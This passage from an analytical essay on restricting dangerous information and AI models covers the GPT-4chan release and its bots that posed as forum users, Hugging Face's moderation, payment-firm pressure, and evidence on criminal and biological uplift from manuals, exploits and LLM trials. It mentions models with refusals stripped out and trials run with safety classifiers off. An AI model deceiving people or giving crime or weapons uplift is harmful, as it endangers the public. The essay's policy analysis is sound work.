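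Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher in Australia, objected that no ethics board would have approved an experiment on people who had not consented, many of them probably teenagers. The argument continued in *Decision to Post*, a discussion KCramer opened on the model's page. There Oakden-Rayner accepted that building and testing such a model was legitimate, but objected to open access and proposed controls like those in medicine, where researchers who want sensitive patient data must register, describe their project and sign an agreement.

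Kilcher asked for an "actual, concrete instance" of harm that people could not have caused with GPT-J or a list of swear words. That was too much to demand within days of the release, because readers of an abusive post can't tell which model wrote it. His comparison with other models was more reasonable, since GPT-J and the forum posts were both public and a competent programmer could have repeated the training. Andrey Kurenkov answered in The Gradient (2022) that the finished model saved people that work, and that Kilcher had also given them the code to run it.

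Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the discussion and called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", but said the company had decided to keep the model after much internal debate. Kilcher had included clear warnings, and Hugging Face had switched off the feature that let visitors try the model in a browser. Delangue thought researchers could use the model to study hateful forums, whose text sometimes ends up in the training data of ordinary models.

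Other users pointed out that switching off the browser feature did not address the main risk, that somebody would download the model and automatically produce large amounts of abuse. Delangue had said the company was working on "gating", which makes people request access, and these users asked why the model should stay open until gating was ready. On 7 June Hugging Face rushed out a first version of gating and applied it to GPT-4chan, then soon disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one of them had put the weights on the Internet Archive and posted the link in the same discussion.

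Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, and one of its employees later admitted that the company should probably have asked him to wait. Delaying the release by a few days, when nobody yet had a copy, would have achieved more than the removal did.

### The statement and its critics

On 21 June Percy Liang and Rob Reich, both professors at Stanford, circulated a statement condemning Kilcher for using the model to deceive people. By 5 July it had 360 signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at Google, Meta and OpenAI. Liang and Reich (2022) conceded there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, such as learning to detect it, but found none for releasing the bots.

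Kilcher's main argument that GPT-4chan had research value was that it scored higher than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Kurenkov explained that all these models did worse than chance on the multiple-choice version, so the extra training may have raised the score only by making the answers more random. Vee (2022), in *Automated Trolling*, gives Kilcher more credit, because a test that ranks such a model as more truthful is evidently a poor test. That is a fair point, but Kilcher could have made it by publishing the scores and giving the weights to researchers who asked, as he was already offering to do with the records of the bots' conversations.

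Dustin Tran, a researcher at Google, also opposed the unrestricted release, but thought that a letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour" (quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*). Kilcher had no hearing, and the signatories were far more powerful in the field than he was. But he had a large audience, and the statement did no more than embarrass him. Oakden-Rayner arguably suffered more, from a stream of transphobic abuse that Kilcher condemned.

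Vee asks whether there is an "AI community" that can set rules. The flu researchers who agreed to pause were doing the experiments themselves. Most of the 360 signatories worked at universities and large companies, while Kilcher needed only free tools and public data to train GPT-4chan. One signatory was Antonis Papasavva, lead author of the paper that had released the 4chan posts as a dataset. The dataset stayed online, so anyone could still train another GPT-4chan.

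American law gave little basis for restricting the model, because most hateful speech is legal and the model was not tied to any particular crime. Hugging Face could still restrict it, and could grant or refuse access to the weights depending on who asked.

### Model hosts since 2025

Hugging Face now has a detailed content policy (*Hugging Face Content Policy*, archived by ConductAtlas and dated April 2025). It prohibits malicious models and requires people to reduce the risk of misuse before uploading anything that could generate child-abuse or pro-terrorist material. The company can remove a model, suspend an account or take the milder step of "unranking" a model. It also calls consent "a core value" and reserves the right to act against content outside the listed categories.

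These rules clearly cover Model C, the model fine-tuned for one crime, if its maker describes it honestly. They would also let Model D's researcher gate access to his model and approve each request himself. The rules are less clear about Model B, but the thousands of models that 10a Labs counted suggest that Hugging Face generally tolerates the removal of refusals.

Hugging Face has applied its rules unevenly. It once removed models that imitated Chinese president Xi Jinping singing but left up similar models of President Biden, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. Perhaps nobody had complained about the Biden models. The site hosts more than two million models, by the Australian eSafety Commissioner's count, so the staff can't examine each one and must rely heavily on outside reports.

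When one site removes models, users also move them to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000 of them. Users then uploaded thousands to Hugging Face under names like "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Researchers at the University of Zurich could supply a list of the deleted models with a digital fingerprint for each file. If hosts shared such lists, they could recognise an exact copy whatever its name, but even a small change to the file would give it a new fingerprint.

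More than a week after that report, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found that the models were still up, although Hugging Face executives had publicly called for an end to non-consensual deepfakes. A year later, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a "near absence" of safeguards against fake intimate images in Spaces, the demos that let visitors run models in a browser. Hugging Face has more control over Spaces than over downloads, because it runs the software itself and can switch it off for everyone. In 2022 it turned off GPT-4chan's browser feature before it restricted anything else.

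### Payment firms and official pressure

Civitai changed its rules partly because payment companies had been pressing it over sexual content. Its card processor dropped it that same month because it still allowed lawful adult images. A payment firm can force a change that years of criticism did not, since a site that can't take cards loses most of its income. But the firm has little reason to distinguish between an AI model made to depict a real woman without her consent and a drawing of a fictional woman, because it earns very little from either and dropping the whole site is cheaper than reviewing its content.

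Officials may be tempted to use this power when they could not pass a law. In 2015 the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop serving Backpage, a website that carried sex advertisements, and both companies did. The Seventh Circuit ordered him to stop threatening them, because he was using the threats to shut down speech he had no power to suppress. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into punishing someone else's speech.

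Two days after the AI Forensics report, a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress asked Delangue how Hugging Face had ensured that the tools on its site complied with the rules. Such questions are probably lawful persuasion, but they would look more like coercion if they came from a regulator that could fine the company.

If a host removes a model, its publisher has few rights in the United States. Hugging Face accepts complaints by email, but it does not have to hold a hearing or follow its earlier decisions. The EU gives users more protection. Its Digital Services Act requires hosts to explain why they removed something and requires all but the smallest platforms to consider appeals. Model D's researcher would benefit most from these rules, because a moderator who sees only the file may mistake him for a criminal.

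C's seller has less to lose from any of these refusals. He can keep his model on his own server and take payment in cryptocurrency, so the private party he depends on most is the criminal forum where he advertises. Those forums sometimes refuse business too. In May 2021, after a ransomware attack shut down a major American fuel pipeline, several banned advertisements for ransomware because ransomware was attracting too much police attention. The gangs kept recruiting through private messages and their own websites.

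## What instructions add to crime, and what restrictions achieved

Every restriction described so far assumes that the manual, program or model lets people commit crimes they could not otherwise have committed, and that taking it away leaves them without a good substitute. These assumptions need separate evidence, because a tool that helps criminals a great deal can still be impossible to suppress, and a completely successful ban can remove a manual that nobody needed.

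### Why a manual in a suspect's home proves little

The Justice Department admitted in 1997 that it could not tell whether the manuals recovered from bombers had caused more bombings. To know what a manual added, one has to know what its owner would have done without it. Suppose a hundred people download the same manual to build a bomb, and twenty succeed. If eighteen of the twenty would have managed with library books, the manual is responsible for two bombs. But the police would find a copy in all twenty homes whether two of the bombers had needed it or all twenty had.

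Better evidence requires comparing people who have the information with similar people who don't, or comparing the periods before and after its publication.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California tested how much a country without nuclear secrets could work out for itself. It hired two physicists with recent doctorates and asked them to design a credible weapon using only public information and some help with computing, as Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*. A third physicist joined later. According to a State Department notice quoted by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, they produced a workable design in about three years of part-time work. The Archive also reports that the participants later learned their bomb, if built, would have been about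 as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

The Nuclear Museum describes a critique of the design by two Livermore scientists, Eby and Germain. Their own calculations, which used computer codes the young physicists did not have, disagreed with the design. Censors removed so much of the critique that outsiders can't tell how serious the disagreement was.

The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about basic bomb design will not stop a few trained physicists for long. It had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much time a secret document would have saved them, which was Judge Warren's main worry when he blocked the hydrogen bomb article. Nobody had to obtain plutonium or build anything. The experiment also didn't test people without a physics degree, whom a manual or a model might help most.

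### Attacks before and after an exploit appears

Software flaws offer far more data, because researchers can date when an exploit was published and count the attacks before and after. An early study, *a note on security disclosures* (Martin, 2000), compared exploit releases with records of defaced websites. Martin thought several cases demonstrated cause and effect, but warned that the data would not remove all doubt.

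The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* used records from nearly 500 organisations on flaws that became public between 2017 and 2020. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reports that the code for about a third of the exploits appeared before the software company had released a patch. In those cases attacks began 98 days earlier on average, and organisations took about 10 days longer to fix the flaw. SC Magazine reports that the signatures security products use to recognise an attack also came later, a median of 27 days after the patch, compared with four days when the patch came first.

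These figures are evidence against the claim that full disclosure speeds up repairs, but they are weaker evidence that publication causes attacks. When criminals are already using a flaw, someone is more likely to capture and publish their code before a repair exists, so early attacks may sometimes cause early publication.

Cyentia also found that flaws with published code were exploited nearly 15 times as much as flaws without it. That comparison is less reliable still, because a serious flaw in a popular product attracts both researchers and criminals. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* adds that published code may help security companies notice attacks that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

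The study gives researchers a fairly good reason to wait for a fix before publishing an exploit. It supports a permanent ban much less, because its comparison of timing includes only flaws whose exploits were eventually published.

### Trials of AI help in the laboratory

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by randomly assigning who gets help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial does not cause disease. Everyone could search the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

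Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, and got further through most of the procedures. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

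The trial makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. So few participants finished the core tasks that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Biologists and experienced forecasters had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, so they overestimated both the novices and the models. Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as a worst case. The trial was easier than reality because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, but better models have appeared since, including some specialised for biology.

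A popular explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily write down. The participants gave some support to this, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so a repeat of the trial would probably find a larger benefit, though the reanalysis measured only the advice and not whether it improved laboratory results. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak protection anyway, but this is an expert judgement based on their own and their colleagues' laboratory experience, not a measurement.

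### Trials at a computer

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave difficult biology problems to 57 novices, some of whom worked on a single problem for up to 13 hours. Novices with AI got about 17% of the answers right, compared with 5% for those with only the internet. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose a little over threefold. On three of four tests, the novices with AI beat experts who had no AI. Nearly 90% of the novices with AI reported no difficulty with the models' safeguards.

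The exception was a long virology task on which the two groups scored about the same. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made no difference because they had given everyone the published paper that the task was based on. If they are right, a good document can sometimes help as much as a model, and much of a model's usefulness comes from finding and explaining published work. But one task is weak evidence, and on this one the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models had refused to answer.

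*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials, which had mixed results. A 2024 trial with 15 teams found no significant benefit from AI in planning a biological attack. A year later, Anthropic reported that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it.

In November 2026 Reflection, a company that publishes open-weight models, reported a trial of its new model, Beam. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Nine of the Beam group and eight of the Kimi group scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for the Beam group and 6.6 for the Kimi group, and most of that gap comes from one person in the Kimi group who scored 56.

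The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The zeros suggest that most of these people got very little out of five hours with a capable model. Beam had answered 61% of questions on a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, roughly double the test makers' expert benchmark, so the knowledge was in the model but the novices failed to use it. However, no group worked with the internet alone, so nobody can tell whether the person who scored 56 did so because of Kimi K3.

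Reflection mainly wanted to know whether Beam would pose marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that from models people can already download. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small increases could each pass the test and still add up to a large one.

None of these trials tested a model that someone had fine-tuned for a crime. They also measured skill, which is only one of the things an attacker needs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as likely.

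### What happened when police closed attack-for-hire sites

The best measurements of what a restriction achieved come from a fairly minor crime, the sale of attacks that flood a website or a rival gamer's connection with traffic until it stops working. Customers of these attack-for-hire sites pay as little as a few dollars a month and need almost no skill, much like the customers of a criminal chatbot. Researchers can count the attacks, so they can see what happens when police close the sites.

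In December 2018 police in several countries seized 15 of the largest sites. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2019 study by Ben Collier and colleagues found that attacks then fell significantly, but only for a few weeks. Collier also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

The police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 sites, about half of those in operation. More than half of the sites came back under new addresses, typically within a day. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% for about six weeks at most. In May 2023 the police seized another 13 addresses. The operators, who by then had practice at reopening, brought every one of those sites back, typically within two days, and the researchers found hardly any effect on attacks.

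Even the 20–40% figure may overstate the effect of the police operation. Vu and colleagues used four sets of attack records, and in two of them attacks also dropped significantly around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable operation. Their statistical model adjusts for the time of year, but the data behind it covered few Christmases.

A much cheaper measure worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements warning people who looked for these services that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Because the other countries serve as a rough control group, this is some of the more convincing evidence in the field. Similar advertisements elsewhere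 in Europe later had mixed results.

The business has continued despite all this. Police seized another 27 sites in December 2024, and KrebsOnSecurity reports that they seized the web addresses of nearly four dozen more services in April 2026.

A similar study of laws against bomb manuals would be hard to do, because homemade bomb attacks are so rare in most countries that even a ban that prevented a third of them might not visibly change the yearly figures.

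### Where the customers went

About a quarter of the internet addresses used to visit the seized sites had been used to visit more than one of them, so many customers already knew where else to go. The sites that came back had lost 80–90% of their visitors, but the total number of attacks recovered. Customers may have moved to sites the police had missed, or a small group of committed users may have been responsible for most of the attacks and kept going.

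Private companies had displaced the trade before. After a large hacking forum banned advertisements for these services, the sellers moved to scattered channels on Telegram and Discord. When PayPal closed their accounts in 2017, their revenue fell considerably, and they switched to cryptocurrency. Such displacement hinders the criminals, because a beginner may not find the new channel or know how to pay. Some operators also left the market after the seizures of 2022 and 2023, and customers began to describe it as less safe.

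There is less evidence that publicity raises demand. The number of visitors to the seized sites briefly jumped by about 50% right after the first seizures, but this was probably existing customers trying one dead site after another, not new ones who had read the news. The hydrogen bomb injunction provoked Charles Hansen, a programmer, into running his design contest, but this is a single case. WormGPT acquired imitators after heavy press coverage, but they might well have appeared without it, since anyone could see that such tools could make money.

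### How much of this applies to models

People who worry about harmful models point out that a model answers follow-up questions. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI improved on most tests as the hours went by, while people with only the internet hardly improved. But the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, and in the laboratory trial the people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells. Conversation gives users a chance to get unstuck, but it is less clear how often novices recognise a bad answer and ask the right next question.

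The claim that a model is more dangerous because it adapts to each user has not been tested directly. To test it, researchers would have to give one group a good manual and another group a model that contained the same information. The virology task in which everyone had the paper comes closest, and it showed no advantage for the model.

Models can already carry out some steps by themselves, and the measurements of this ability are stronger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents beat the median expert on several computer-based biology tasks, and that other systems have planned and run physical experiments. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory procedure the model can complete on its own, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). If novices in the older trials failed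 because of poor manual skill or bad questions, a model that can do the work without them could make those failures irrelevant. This may already be true for fraud and computer intrusion, where all the work happens on a computer.

People can copy a model's files as easily as a text, and 10a Labs counted thousands of repackaged models. A downloaded model for fraud might outlast an exploit kit like Blackhole, because fraudulent messages still work after companies fix their software. No one has measured how quickly such models go out of date, though, and better filters could shorten their useful life.

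The studies of attack-for-hire sites are therefore most relevant to the seller of Model C, the model fine-tuned for one crime, if he keeps it on his own server. After a seizure of the server, he could probably reopen within days from a spare copy of the weights. If his customers have the weights, a seizure would only stop him from recruiting new customers.

Those new customers may be the easiest to discourage. Only about 2% of visits to the seized attack sites came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's address, so most visitors took no precautions. Many buyers of criminal chatbots, who also pay for convenience, are probably just as careless. Warning advertisements aimed at people who search for such chatbots would cost little. A police force could run them in one country but not in its neighbours, as Britain in effect did in 2018, and see whether fraud complaints diverge.
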